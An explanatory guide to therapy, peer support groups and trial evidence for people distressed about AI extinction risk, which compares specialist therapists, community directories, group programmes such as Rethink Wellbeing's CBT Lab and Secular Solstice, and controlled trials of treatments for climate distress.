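The usual argument for seeing a specialist is that clients otherwise waste time explaining their work. Ramaiz writes that people who work in AI probably spend their first few sessions describing the job and what makes it unusual, and that researchers leave feeling disconnected from the therapist.

The time it takes to explain AI risk to a therapist is, alone, a weak reason to insist on a specialist. Suppose a session costs $200 and a client spends three sessions explaining, which costs $600. If a specialist charges $50 more per session, the higher fee cancels that saving after 12 sessions. Waiting three months for the specialist would also mean three more months of poor sleep.

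Clients can shorten the explanation by sending the therapist a one-page note before the first session. The teacher might write that he thinks extinction is 40 per cent likely by 2050, that informed people give both much lower and much higher figures, and that he doesn't expect the therapist to settle the question. He could then say that he wants to sleep through the night and stop snapping at his wife. The therapist most needs to know these goals, and they require no technical explanation.

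Explaining the danger to a therapist can be useful too. If the teacher has only discussed AI with people who share his fears, he may discover that one step in his reasoning rests on hearsay. He may also find that he speaks calmly about extinction but starts crying when he mentions his pupils.

The feeling of disconnection is a better reason for wanting a specialist, because clients do better with therapists they trust. Jennings, a trustee of the Mental Health Navigator, has described comments volunteered in a survey of the effective altruism community. Six people had struggled to find therapists who accepted their values or whom they could trust. Some had met therapists who considered it pathological to want to do as much good as possible. Four people said or implied that they needed a therapist aligned with effective altruism. One cared more about finding a good listener, and another thought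 an outsider's view would help.

These comments are few, and they concern moral values more than AI. Some of the therapists worried that their clients would lose themselves in helping others, which is a reasonable concern in a community where many people feel guilty about resting. But a client who hears that their values are an illness is unlikely to stay in therapy long enough to learn whether the therapist has a point.

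A therapist who shares the client's assumptions can fail to question them. Suppose a researcher says that she obviously can't take a holiday in August because the next two years will decide everything. A specialist who often hears this from clients may accept it and move on to asking about her sleep. An outsider would probably ask why two weeks in August would make a difference, and she might realise that she doesn't know. But the same outsider might then ask whether AI is just a clever search engine, which would leave her feeling alone for the rest of the session.

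People tend to like therapists who agree with them, so the Frontier Therapist Network will have to guard against its nominations favouring clinicians who already accept the community's forecasts. It would help to invite an informed sceptic to teach part of the course, and to have therapists practise questioning a client's plans without disputing their p(doom).

Specialists in a small field are also more likely to know people in their clients' lives. The researcher's therapist may be treating her manager, or the friend she fell out with over a job at an AI company. Therapists have rules about confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but she may still hold back if she expects to meet her therapist at a party. She can ask how the therapist handles these overlaps on the first call.

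A specialist is most valuable when the problem can't be separated from the field, as when an engineer is deciding whether to resign over a safety concern and can't easily explain the decision to anyone else. It also makes sense to look for one after two ordinary therapists have dismissed the fear. For insomnia, depression or compulsive checking, a therapist's experience with the condition probably matters more than knowledge of AI. Similarly, Jennings thinks, from talking to a few people, that coaches who understand effective altruism are more useful for some career questions, while clinicians who are willing to listen seem fine for diagnosis and therapy. The Mental Health Navigator also cautions against giving too much weight to whether help is specific to the community.

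No study has compared specialists with other therapists for AI-risk distress, so a client has to judge from a first conversation. It should help to ask whether the therapist has treated people afraid of something that could really happen, such as the return of a cancer, and what the therapist would do if they and the client disagreed about how likely the feared outcome was. Both "I'd help you see that it's irrational" and "I'm terrified too" are bad answers to the second question.

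### Cost, licences and what a listing vouches for

In the United States, a therapist outside a client's insurance network often charges about $150 to $250 a session. The client pays the full amount upfront and can sometimes claim part of it back. At $200 a week, three months of treatment costs about $2,600. *A step by step guide to finding a good therapist* recommends university training clinics to people who need a lower fee. Therapists at these clinics aren't fully licensed yet but work under an experienced supervisor. Some employers and universities also pay for counselling. In England, adults can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which is free. In Australia, family doctors can refer patients for subsidised sessions.

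American therapists generally need a licence in the state where the client is during the session, even for video sessions. Someone who leaves Ohio for a ten-week AI safety fellowship in California may have to stop seeing their therapist just as the pressure begins, so it's worth asking the therapist about this before moving. Coaches need no licence and can work across borders more easily. They can help someone plan a week or prepare for a hard conversation with a manager, but they aren't a substitute for a clinician when someone is seriously depressed.

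A directory listing can be weak evidence that a therapist is good. On an older sign-up form, the Navigator (also called MentNav) told providers that their entries would become public as soon as they pressed "submit", so nobody could check them first. It did ask for credentials and for the kinds of client who would be a good or poor fit, which is useful if providers answer honestly. Reviews from community members add some information, but they may reflect how much clients like a therapist rather than whether the therapy is helping.

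Other groups' directories have different entry requirements. Therapists volunteer for the American Alpine Club's *Mental Health Directory* because they understand climbing, and the club tells users to ask where each one is allowed to practise. Therapists on CPT for PTSD's *CPT Provider Roster* must have met set requirements for delivering cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for trauma. The Frontier Therapist Network will fall between the two if it lists licensed clinicians who have attended two classes. A listing there would show that a therapist knows something about AI risk, but not that they are good at treating fear.

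General directories can include therapists who don't list the advertised specialty or have no room for new clients. The first few profiles in TherapyFinder's *148+ Existential Crisis Therapists in San Francisco, CA* include one of each. The site marks some practitioners whose licences a third party has verified. Clients can also look up a licence on the regulator's website, which usually takes a few minutes.

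### Full lists and few inquiries

People in AI safety write on the EA Forum that suitable therapists are scarce, though some of those offering help say they lack clients. The person whose post started the dispute over what Greenberg's survey means had looked for a therapist and hadn't found the existing lists very helpful. A coach replied that the community has plenty of capacity, citing the 80 providers on the Navigator and 122 members of an online channel for coaches and therapists. In nearly five years of professional coaching, the coach had received about a dozen inquiries from the community outside conferences and taken on fewer than half of those people.

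Both could be right, because few of the providers on a list can treat any particular client. Suppose a woman in Colorado wants a therapist who takes her insurance. The numbers below are invented, except for the 80.

| Condition | Providers left |
|---|---|
| On the list | 80 |
| Therapists, not coaches | 50 |
| Licensed in Colorado | 6 |
| Taking new clients | 3 |
| Accept her insurance | 0 |

She would be telling the truth when she said she found nobody, and so would the coaches she skipped when they said nobody called. The coach's experience is also weak evidence about therapists, because it comes from one person who admits to not promoting the business very hard, and because a client with depression has good reason to look for a clinician instead.

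Many people may not know the lists exist. A charity that runs group programmes for the community says it struggles to reach people who don't read the forums, even though the programmes are free. Others may know about the lists but never use them, because someone who can't stop working at nine in the evening is unlikely to spend the next hour comparing 80 profiles.

The Navigator's history suggests that searching was a large part of the problem. When volunteers offered to find a suitable provider for people, so many applied that the service stopped taking new applications while it worked through its waiting list. This demand shows that people wanted someone to search for them, but not how many would have paid for therapy afterwards, because the search help was free.

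Training more specialists would help the woman in Colorado only if some of them were licensed there and took her insurance. A forum commenter who works in mental health doubts that many clinicians can specialise at present, given staff shortages and burnout in the profession. It would probably be cheaper to bring back a person who does the searching and to keep the existing lists up to date. The National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC) runs the *Behavioral Health Professionals Directory* (2020) for American firefighters and other emergency workers. To keep it current, the council removes any therapist who doesn't answer an inquiry within four business days, and relists them once they confirm that they are ready to accept patients.

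Until the community's lists have a similar rule, clients should expect some therapists not to reply. The woman in Colorado could write to five on the same day, including at least two with no background in AI risk, and give each her state, her insurer and one sentence about the problem.

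## Peer support groups and community resources

While the woman in Colorado waits for replies, she could join a group. Most cost little or nothing and don't require an insurer's approval. A group may also suit this kind of fear. According to *Feelings about the end of the world*, people tend to avoid talking about extinction because they don't want to sound extreme or callous, or to upset anyone, but coming to terms with something so enormous is harder alone.

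People use "peer support" for four quite different things.

| | Who runs it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Structured programme | Trained volunteers, ideally with a clinician supervising | The same few people meet weekly and work through a course |
| Sharing circle | A host or moderator | People take turns to say how they feel, usually without debate |
| Activist group | Campaigners | Members plan and carry out tasks, and support one another along the way |
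| List of resources | Volunteer editors | A reader chooses essays, exercises or therapists alone |

A campaign's planning call will frustrate someone who wants to cry about her children, and a support circle won't provide exercises to practise.

### Rethink Wellbeing's CBT groups

The best-documented programme is the CBT Lab, which the charity Rethink Wellbeing has run for the effective altruism community since 2023. It teaches CBT and acceptance-based methods to people struggling with problems such as perfectionism, procrastination and existential dread. In the current version (Rethink Wellbeing, 2026), each participant meets four to six peers online for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, practises alone for a month, and rejoins the group in week 12. Including reading and exercises, the course takes four to five hours a week.

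The full price of the course in 2024 was $550, with stipends for people who couldn't afford it. A grant now makes it free for people "committed to doing a lot of good". They pay a $200 deposit, or under $50 if they live in a lower-income country or are short of money. They get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. Applications for this winter closed on 5 October.

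The facilitators are volunteers trained by the charity, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open*, the announcement for 2024, says facilitators also take the course themselves. Rethink Wellbeing reports that participants gave them an average of 9.3 out of 10 in nearly 1,000 weekly ratings, though a high rating doesn't show that a volunteer could handle a crisis.

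The charity and a university partner evaluated the course by following 218 participants in three yearly cohorts from the start of the course to week 12 (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*).

| Cohort | Depression score, before and after (out of 24) | Fall in anxiety score (out of 21) | Sessions attended |
|---|---|---|---|
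| 2023 | 8.7 to 6.8 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.9 to 7.3 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.6 to 6.2 | 2.1 | 90% |

The average depression score started just below 10, the usual threshold for probable depression, and fell by about two points. The fall in anxiety was statistically significant only in 2025. The three main outcomes were general (mental health burden, positive mental health and productivity), so the results don't show whether anyone became less afraid of AI.

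These figures also don't show that the course caused the improvement, because nobody measured a similar group who didn't take it. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later anyway. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges this but says the changes are similar to those in randomised trials of similar courses. This comparison is weak support, because a trial usually reports how much more the treated group improved than the untreated group, while these figures include any improvement that would have happened without the course.

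In 2024 the charity also offered a version of the course with less guidance and another based on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in outcomes between the three versions, although with 37 to 57 people in each they could have missed one. People in the version with less guidance attended 51 per cent of sessions, compared with 81 per cent in the standard course. A facilitator may help keep people coming, but participants chose their own version, and those who wanted less guidance may have been less committed from the start.

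### Eight extra hours a week

Staff at Rethink Wellbeing say the course can add four to eight productive hours a week. The higher figure comes from the 2024 course. *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* says participants reported working 2.7 more hours a week and being about 19 per cent more productive while working, which the charity counts as another 5.2 hours.

2.7 + 5.2 = 7.9 hours

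Two-thirds of the gain is therefore people's own rating of their productivity, and someone who feels less depressed may judge the same work more kindly. The average also leaves out people who didn't finish. Of the 59 who started, eight dropped out and three skipped the survey in week 12. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls:

7.9 × 48 ÷ 59 = 6.4 hours

Nobody knows how much of the remaining 6.4 hours the course caused. The charity values the gain at $8,900 to $12,100 a year by assuming it lasts all year, which a 12-week result can't establish. For people who can't switch off after work, 2.7 more hours at their desks may be a sign that the course failed.

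People who finish the course report feeling better and getting more done, and the course is plausibly part of the reason. But the eight-hour figure is not a sound estimate of the course's effect. After its first course, Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for 2024, but participants that year chose their own format instead. A trial would have been easy in 2023, when more than 350 people applied and the charity served 55. It could have picked participants at random from the suitable applicants and surveyed the rest.

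A forum commenter worried that participants would feel obliged to become more productive. The programme manager replied that the charity mentions productivity to attract people, but uses the sessions to question the belief that they must be productive to be worth anything. The charity also counts greater commitment to effective altruism as a benefit. In 2024 a fifth of participants reported feeling more committed, and none reported feeling less committed. Feeling less committed might have been better for someone like the person who gave up a job working with children and regretted it.

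There is stronger evidence that people without clinical qualifications can deliver a set course. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* (Xue, Massazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews projects including several for survivors of storms and floods. In a randomised trial in Haiti, local lay workers ran a three-day course for 144 people, who then had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma than a control group. Lay-led courses in Tuvalu and the Philippines also did better than no course, though the benefits shrank within months. But these people were recovering from a disaster that had already happened. Those in Haiti also drew up household emergency plans for the next disaster, which people cannot do for human extinction.

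### Crews of four

Microsolidarity is a cheaper and less formal approach. Second Renaissance's *Microsolidarity* traces it to a 2018 proposal by Richard D. Bartlett for small mutual-aid groups in which people work on their personal development together. An organiser in the effective altruism and rationalist communities later tried it with "crews" of about four people, who met weekly by video for six weeks. Some crews formed around a shared interest such as AI safety.

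After an introductory session, each member had a 90-minute meeting about a problem of their own, such as impostor syndrome or a break-up. The member talked for 15 to 20 minutes while the others asked only clarifying questions. The others then described what they had heard and how it made them feel. They could suggest solutions only after the member had responded. This format would let someone frightened by AI finish describing the fear before anyone disputed her estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

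The organiser found these sessions profound, but didn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved. People gradually stopped turning up to his first three crews, so he began setting an end date. He also put at most one person he knew in real life in each crew, which makes gossip less likely.

### Groups open to anyone

Most of these programmes recruit from the effective altruism community, but at least two groups have invited the general public to talk about their feelings about AI. In late 2025 the AI Feelings Circle held free online meetings every second Saturday, with three to nine people. A moderator gives each person two uninterrupted turns of a set length during the hour, and nobody debates. People can sign up under an alias, just listen, or leave early, and AI enthusiasts are welcome too. That range of opinion might help someone who has only heard from pessimists, but a person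 grieving for humanity may not want to speak right after someone who is excited about AI art.

The Undenial Club in San Francisco focuses on existential risk and describes itself as a monthly discussion. Its host, Ori Nagel, has training in peer support from a local mental health association. The club has also offered an online meeting through PauseAI's chat server. It has cancelled at least one in-person meeting, so anyone interested may want to check that meetings are still taking place.

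The Undenial Club says it isn't a place to debate who is right, yet it asks members to "take the experts at their word". It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years and Yudkowsky's remark that people are already "walking dead", and compares such forecasts to a diagnosis of terminal cancer. But a patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next twenty years doesn't have a terminal illness. A member who thinks the risk is low may also hesitate to say so in a group named after overcoming denial.

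Activist groups offer a different kind of company. PauseAI volunteers host a welcome call every two weeks and may also call new members individually, mainly to discuss the organisation's mission and how they can get involved. Campaigning itself may or may not relieve fear.

Other gatherings are even less structured. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic where a couple of dozen people from AI companies, research nonprofits and protest groups discussed slowing AI down. They disagreed openly about whether safety was an engineering problem, but everyone the reporter spoke to felt an urgency that was changing their plans. A protest organiser said he now walks into the road while cars are still coming, because he thinks so little time is left that saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit. The real risk is surely much higher, but nobody at a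 picnic is responsible for telling him so or asking how he is doing.

### What climate groups have measured

People frightened by climate change have had similar groups for longer. Xue and colleagues searched for programmes in 2022 and found these among them.

| Programme | What happens | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Climate cafés | Informal meetings where people share feelings and encourage collective action | None reported |
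| Good Grief Network | Ten weeks of peer-led sessions, modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous | Internal: participants felt less alone and more able to act |
| All We Can Save circles | Six to ten people read a book of that name together over ten sessions | A survey with unpublished results |
| Carbon Conversations | Six sessions on emotions and cutting emissions, with two trained volunteers | Survey of 113 participants, plus interviews |

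One of the few numerical results comes from the Carbon Conversations survey, in which half of the participants agreed that taking part had helped them face their worries about climate change. Of the 24 programmes that Xue and colleagues found outside academic journals, including the cafés, the network and the reading circles, none reported a formal evaluation and only three reported any positive results. The popularity of climate cafés is therefore not evidence that an AI café would work, though newer studies may have appeared since the search.

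These differences matter to anyone starting a group for people distressed by AI risk. A café needs only a room and a host, and a newcomer can try it once. A ten-week group gives people time to trust one another, but someone who misses the start may have to wait months for the next one. A reading circle gives shy members something to discuss other than themselves, but ten weeks of reading about extinction might leave some of them feeling worse.

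### Secular Solstice

*Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* (2025) describes Secular Solstice as a ceremony that rationalist communities hold around the longest night of the year, moving from light to darkness and back to light. Raymond Arnold, who asked Yudkowsky to write about staying sane, started it with 19 friends in a New York apartment in 2011. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that in December 2025 he led nearly 500 people in Berkeley through songs and speeches about human extinction. Arnold told the audience that he didn't think humanity would make it, and later speakers offered ways to live with that possibility.

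Arnold wanted people to grieve in advance so that a vague fear would affect them less. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), he writes that he expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism and did not want to convert the rest. He held three rehearsals, invited people he thought would dislike the event, and rewrote speeches after hearing their feedback. He told the audience they could step out during the dark part, and afterwards offered a refund and a conversation to anyone who left feeling worse.

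Many people found the evening moving, and one wrote that it had made her feel seen. Another attendee left angry and sad, calling it "depression as a service", and could barely find the sessions meant to help people calm down afterwards. Some people walked out halfway, before the speeches that were supposed to help them. Arnold thinks his biggest mistake was not telling people, before the dark part began, how hard he had worked to make sure they would leave better off. He doesn't think it would be healthy to repeat the theme every year.

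A ceremony can also put pressure on people who don't share its assumptions. In a discussion of *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*, an organiser of several Solstices told a visitor who had felt out of place that the event presupposes a worldview without arguing for it. A speaker can reduce the pressure by presenting more than one view of the odds. *Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander, is a solstice speech from the year of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay. In it, Scott Alexander sides with experts who think humanity's chances are pretty good, then asks how people should live if those experts are wrong.

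### A list with no host

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources by Scammell and DivineMango, suits people who don't want to talk to strangers. The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The list groups essays by whether they offer comfort or determination. It also includes practices such as meditation and deliberate grieving, as well as therapists and coaches whose sessions range from free to $500. The editors include conflicting advice on purpose, because what helps one person can harm another.

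One link concerns "heroic responsibility", the idea that whatever goes wrong is your fault, even if someone else was in charge. The editors say it may help people who feel helpless but crush those who already feel overburdened. A commenter described the second reaction, saying that trying to take the idea seriously had led to self-blame so extreme that it involved feeling partly demonic. The commenter thought the link did not belong in a guide to good mental health. Someone reading the guide alone has no group members who might notice such a reaction. Some of the listed therapists may also be unavailable, since one was already fully booked in 2023.

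### Choosing or running a group

Friends who repeatedly discuss the same problem often become both closer and more anxious. Psychologists call this co-rumination and have studied it mostly in teenagers. Nobody seems to have measured it in groups about AI. Members would find it hard to notice, because they could leave feeling fond of one another as well as more frightened. Giving each member a timed turn to speak limits co-rumination by preventing two people from feeding each other's fears, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Exercises and a fixed end date probably help too.

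A host can make it easier for members to disagree by inviting people with different estimates of AI risk and not asking anyone to state theirs. If the host is pessimistic, it's better to say so once, as a personal view, than to put that pessimism in the group's name.

Privacy is harder to protect in a small profession, where one group member may later interview another for a job. When someone raised this concern about the CBT Lab, Rethink Wellbeing pointed to versions in which people confide in only one partner or take part without their real names. But if someone in an online circle says he wants to die and then leaves the call, a host who knows only his alias can't send help. Hosts should ask for a phone number and location in advance, explain when they would use them, and keep crisis numbers at hand. They should also say plainly that the group is no substitute for treatment.

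The woman in Colorado could try a group three times, noting how she sleeps after each meeting and what she does the next day. If she spends each of those days searching for new forecasts, she should leave the group, even if she likes the people.

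## Trials of treatments for climate distress

No randomised trial of a treatment for AI-risk distress seems to exist. The nearest controlled evidence comes from a small body of research on climate distress. One small Swedish trial treated adults who had sought help. Most of the other trials tested lessons, videos or outings on young people who had not sought help.

### Online therapy in Sweden

Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) tested internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (ICBT) with 60 adults aged 23 to 73, recruited mainly through social media advertisements. They randomly assigned 30 to start treatment at once and 30 to a wait-list.

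*Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week programme, called ClimateCope. Everyone began with an introduction and finished with a plan for keeping up what they had learned. For the six weeks in between, the team chose modules to suit each person's questionnaire answers, telephone interview and requests. Each module contained explanation, exercises and worksheets. The therapists sent written feedback every week and answered other messages within 24 hours. They were five psychology students who had finished their clinical training and worked under three licensed psychologists.

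The material treated distress as an understandable response, taught people ways to cope and encouraged them to act on their values. It was designed not to question whether climate change is real or how serious it is. A therapist who works on the programmer's checking and sleep without disputing his 30 per cent estimate would be doing something similar.

After eight weeks the treated group was better off than the wait-list group on four of eight outcomes.

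| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 | 0.34 to 1.40 |
| Stress | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Quality of life | 0.79 | 0.26 to 1.32 |
| Climate distress | 0.79 | 0.26 to 1.32 |
| Anxiety | No significant difference | |
| Insomnia | No significant difference | |
| Alcohol use | No significant difference | |
| Pro-environmental behaviour | No significant difference | |

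The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.79, a randomly chosen treated person would be less distressed than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the treatment did nothing.

The trial did not find that the treatment reduced anxiety, which is a drawback for people who seek help because they are frightened. The treatment may ease low mood and stress more than fear, but the trial was too small to tell. With 30 people in each group, it had only about a 48 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5.

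Lindhe and colleagues conclude that internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy can reduce distress "without reducing pro-environmental behaviour". That would reassure people who fear that therapy will make them complacent, but the trial was too small to establish it. Although there was no sign that treatment reduced such behaviour, the trial couldn't have ruled out a reduction of half a standard deviation, even if the two groups had behaved identically on average.

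### How much the treatment itself helped

The intervals in the table show how imprecise the results are. For two groups of 30, a standard approximation is:

95% interval ≈ d ± 1.96 × √(2/30 + d²/120)

For climate distress this gives an effect of 0.79 ± 0.53, so the true effect could be small or very large. If one person were picked at random from each group, the treated person would be the less distressed 57 per cent of the time at the bottom of the range and 82 per cent at the top. This assumes that everyone answered the final questionnaires, and missing answers would widen the range. According to the trial's registration, as copied on MedPath, the researchers planned to enrol 120 people. With 60 in each group, the range would have been roughly 0.4 to 1.2.

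Small trials that find a significant benefit also tend to overestimate it. With 30 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.3, every trial of this size that found a significant benefit would overestimate it by more than 70 per cent. A larger trial of ClimateCope would therefore probably find a smaller effect, though possibly still a useful one.

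The treated group did better than the wait-list group, which had the same chance to recover without treatment. People recovering by themselves therefore can't explain the difference, though it could explain the CBT Lab's before-and-after results.

Because the trial compared treatment with a wait-list, it can't show how much the CBT exercises themselves helped. For eight weeks, the treated group could also expect to get better and had a weekly message from someone who took their distress seriously. People on the wait-list had neither, and some may have put off looking for other help because they knew treatment was coming. To find out what the exercises added, researchers would need a comparison group that got just as many friendly messages but no CBT. Even then, they wouldn't know which modules worked, because people did different ones.

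The measure of climate distress is another weak point. The team developed its own questionnaire, the ClimateCope Index. The registration copied on MedPath describes a 33-item version that measures coping strategies and gives higher scores for more helpful ones, but the later interview study used a version called CCI-15 as a measure of distress. If some questions are about coping, people who have spent eight weeks learning to cope may score better without being any less upset. The depression result is more convincing on this point, since the registration lists the Beck Depression Inventory, a long-established questionnaire.

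### What participants said a year later

A year after treatment, Lindhe's team sent all 60 participants another questionnaire. Twenty-three completed it, and nine of them agreed to a telephone interview. By then the wait-list group had also received the treatment, so there was no untreated group for comparison and the trial can't show whether the benefit lasted.

Many of the nine told Lindhe and colleagues that their feelings about climate change were much the same as before, but that they now handled them differently. One woman no longer felt "doomsday panic". She still often thought about the climate during the day, but with what she called a sober concern that no longer limited her life. Another had decided that feeling worse did nothing for the climate, so she might as well feel as good as she could. A third had learned to let a feeling come, knowing it wouldn't last forever. These accounts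 fit the aims of acceptance-based therapy.

Several participants found the programme hard work. A new module arrived every week, and one woman said she'd had to look at "monsters" she had carefully tucked away. Russia invaded Ukraine during the treatment, and to another participant, preventing a world war seemed more urgent than her worry about the climate. Some disliked having only written contact with their therapist. One would rather have had a conversation with a psychologist, because she needed somewhere to talk.

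Participants also differed in what they did about the climate after treatment. One woman who had wanted to become an activist but felt stuck became one. Another replaced her heating system. A third turned down some volunteer work and accepted that she would do less for a while. The average amount of climate action can therefore stay the same even when some people do more and others do less, and doing less may be a good result for someone close to burnout.

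The nine people interviewed were not representative. Eight were women, eight had been to college or university, and all nine had lower climate distress scores after treatment, so the interviews left out people it hadn't helped. The interviewer had helped write the programme and been one of the therapists, which may have made people reluctant to criticise it.

The trial's 60 participants were volunteers too, people who had recognised themselves in an advertisement about climate distress and agreed to weeks of reading and written exercises. The treatment might work less well for someone whose doctor refers them, or who is too exhausted to finish a worksheet.

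### Two school programmes

School programmes have done less well. In *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (2025), Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues randomly assigned 86 girls aged 15 and 16 at an Irish school to a nature programme or their usual lessons, and followed up 83 of them. For four weeks, the girls in the programme received weekly AI-generated messages that taught them about climate change and encouraged them to act. They then spent half a day by the river Shannon, where they planted trees, helped to restore the river and tried forest bathing (spending quiet time among trees). Ten of the 43 girls in the programme received the messages but missed the trip.

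*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* (Léger-Goodes, Herba and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with children aged 9 to 12 in Quebec. Once a week for seven weeks, two classes made art for half an hour and discussed a philosophical question for 20 minutes. One week they drew the planet as it might look in 50 years and talked about hope and despair. Another week they painted a rock with something in nature they would like to take care of. Two other classes at the same school went on a wait-list. The analysis covers 87 children.

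Both trials used versions of the same eco-anxiety questionnaire, though they scored it differently.

| Group | Eco-anxiety before | Eco-anxiety after |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, nature programme (out of 39) | 7.7 | 13.4 |
| Ireland, usual lessons (out of 39) | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Quebec, arts and philosophy (out of 3) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Quebec, wait-list (out of 3) | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The Irish programme increased the girls' eco-anxiety by 7.2 points relative to the control group (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 10.7). Glynn and colleagues nonetheless describe this increase as "favoring the intervention". The girls' climate capability, meaning their understanding of climate change and their motivation to act on it, rose by 8.2 points more than the control group's. Girls whose capability rose more also tended to become more eco-anxious. The researchers suggest that some eco-anxiety may be useful because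 it motivates people.

They could be right, since the girls worried and brooded more but the questionnaire showed no clear increase in disruption to their daily lives. One girl told an interviewer that she felt better because the programme let her do her part. However, ISRCTN's *An intervention to reduce eco-anxiety and increase climate engagement* (2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, says that one aim was to find out "how we can reduce their anxiety about the climate crisis". The programme failed by that standard. It may still be a good way to teach climate science to teenagers who aren't very worried, but there is no reason to offer it to a frightened person as a treatment.

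In the Quebec trial, eco-anxiety fell by about the same amount in children who took part in the art and philosophy programme and in those who didn't. If Léger-Goodes and colleagues had measured only the two classes that took part, they might have credited the programme with the improvement. In their earlier pilot with one class, the children and their teacher liked the programme and thought it helped. The researchers suggest that the weather explains the fall in eco-anxiety. The children filled in the first questionnaire in February, during a record mild spell that melted the snow, when adults were probably talking about climate change. There was less talk of it by April.

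The programme didn't increase the children's use of meaning-focused coping either, one of its main aims. Average scores did not change in either group. The researchers point out that seven weeks may be too short for a ten-year-old to develop a new way of finding meaning. The children also had so little eco-anxiety at the start that it could hardly fall further, and those on the wait-list may have heard about the activities from friends.

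Léger-Goodes and colleagues take some comfort from finding no sign that the discussions upset the children, since parents and teachers worry about this. But the trial was no better at detecting harm than benefit. The researchers put its power to detect a moderate effect at 67 per cent, and that figure treats the 87 children as independent of one another. Children in the same class share a teacher and hear the same conversations. If their scores had a correlation of only 0.05 within each class, 87 children would provide about as much information as 43 unconnected ones:

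87 ÷ (1 + 20.75 × 0.05) ≈ 43

Each child had an average of 20.75 classmates in the analysis. With only two classes in each group, one anxious teacher could also have affected the result.

### Videos and writing exercises

Other experiments have tested interventions much shorter than a course. In one, which was far larger than any of the trials above, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 American teenagers to watch one of three 110-second videos. The same teenager appeared in all three, and was keen to take action in one, defeatist in another and talking about something unrelated in the third. The positive video didn't reduce climate anxiety.

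The published paper lists hope as the main outcome and anxiety among the secondary ones, the reverse of the registration copied on Veeva. The change makes the trial look more successful because the failure to reduce anxiety seems less important. That failure is still one of the more reliable findings in this field, since the trial had enough participants that it should have detected quite a small effect. It is also unsurprising, given that the video lasted less than two minutes.

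Asking people to reflect on the danger can increase their anxiety, at least for a while. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports an experiment in which people who read messages presenting climate change as close to home became more anxious than a control group, and people who wrote about their own reflections became more anxious still. This might help explain the Irish result, since those girls also got a weekly reminder of the problem. The experiment doesn't show that the programmer's written exercise is harmful, because he repeats it and his therapist checks whether he is coping better by the end of the month.

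Researchers have also measured climate anxiety in trials of educational programmes for nursing students. Selim and Atta tested a video-based programme with 140 students, and a registration copied on Syfrah describes a trial of peer education with 84. Like the Irish programme, both mainly teach students about climate change, and they can succeed at that while leaving students more worried.

### What experts recommend and what anyone has tested

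Experts were recommending treatments for eco-anxiety long before anyone ran these trials. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* (Baudon and Jachens, 2021) found 34 publications from 2005 to 2019. Twenty were conceptual or reflective papers, and others included magazine articles and a blog post. None was a randomised trial. Only four reported empirical research, and only two of those evaluated a treatment. One was the Carbon Conversations survey, and the other studied a group that met to discuss dreams related to eco-anxiety. Members said the group helped them work through difficult emotions.

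The recommendations fell under five themes. The table sets each beside the closest test among the trials above.

| Recommendation | Closest controlled test |
|---|---|
| Build the client's inner resilience | Less distress after ICBT in Sweden, no difference after arts and philosophy in Quebec |
| Encourage the client to act | More capability but more eco-anxiety in Ireland |
| Connect the client with nature | The same Irish programme, which combined nature with action and information |
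| Find company and support in a group | None |
| Have therapists learn about climate change and face their own feelings about it | None |

Thirty-one of the 34 publications recommended something under the first heading, which covers a wide range of approaches. Some therapists would ask a client to name the true emergencies and the skills she could bring to them. Others would help her grieve, or teach her to accept that good and bad things are happening at the same time. Psychoanalytic writers, the largest school in the review, would explore how her history shapes her reaction. The Swedish trial supports one package of CBT exercises and isn't evidence for everything else under the heading.

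The only treatment with good results in a controlled trial was one that people did alone at a computer, although Baudon and Jachens particularly recommended group work, and the psychoanalysts, Jungians and ecotherapists all valued it. Some of the people in the trial wished for more human contact, so a group might have suited them better, but it could equally have helped them less, since no trial has compared the two.

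*A Multiple Needs Framework for Climate Change Anxiety Interventions*, another systematic review, examines how treatments affect other people and the environment as well as the client. A programme could, for example, calm its members but also make them less active, or divide a group of friends. The review concludes that taking action, managing emotions and strengthening social ties benefit the widest range of outcomes, and that some other approaches may worsen at least one. This doesn't mean the benefits are large. Lindhe and colleagues note that the review's evidence that treatments work was qualitative, meaning it came from what people said in interviews and similar sources.

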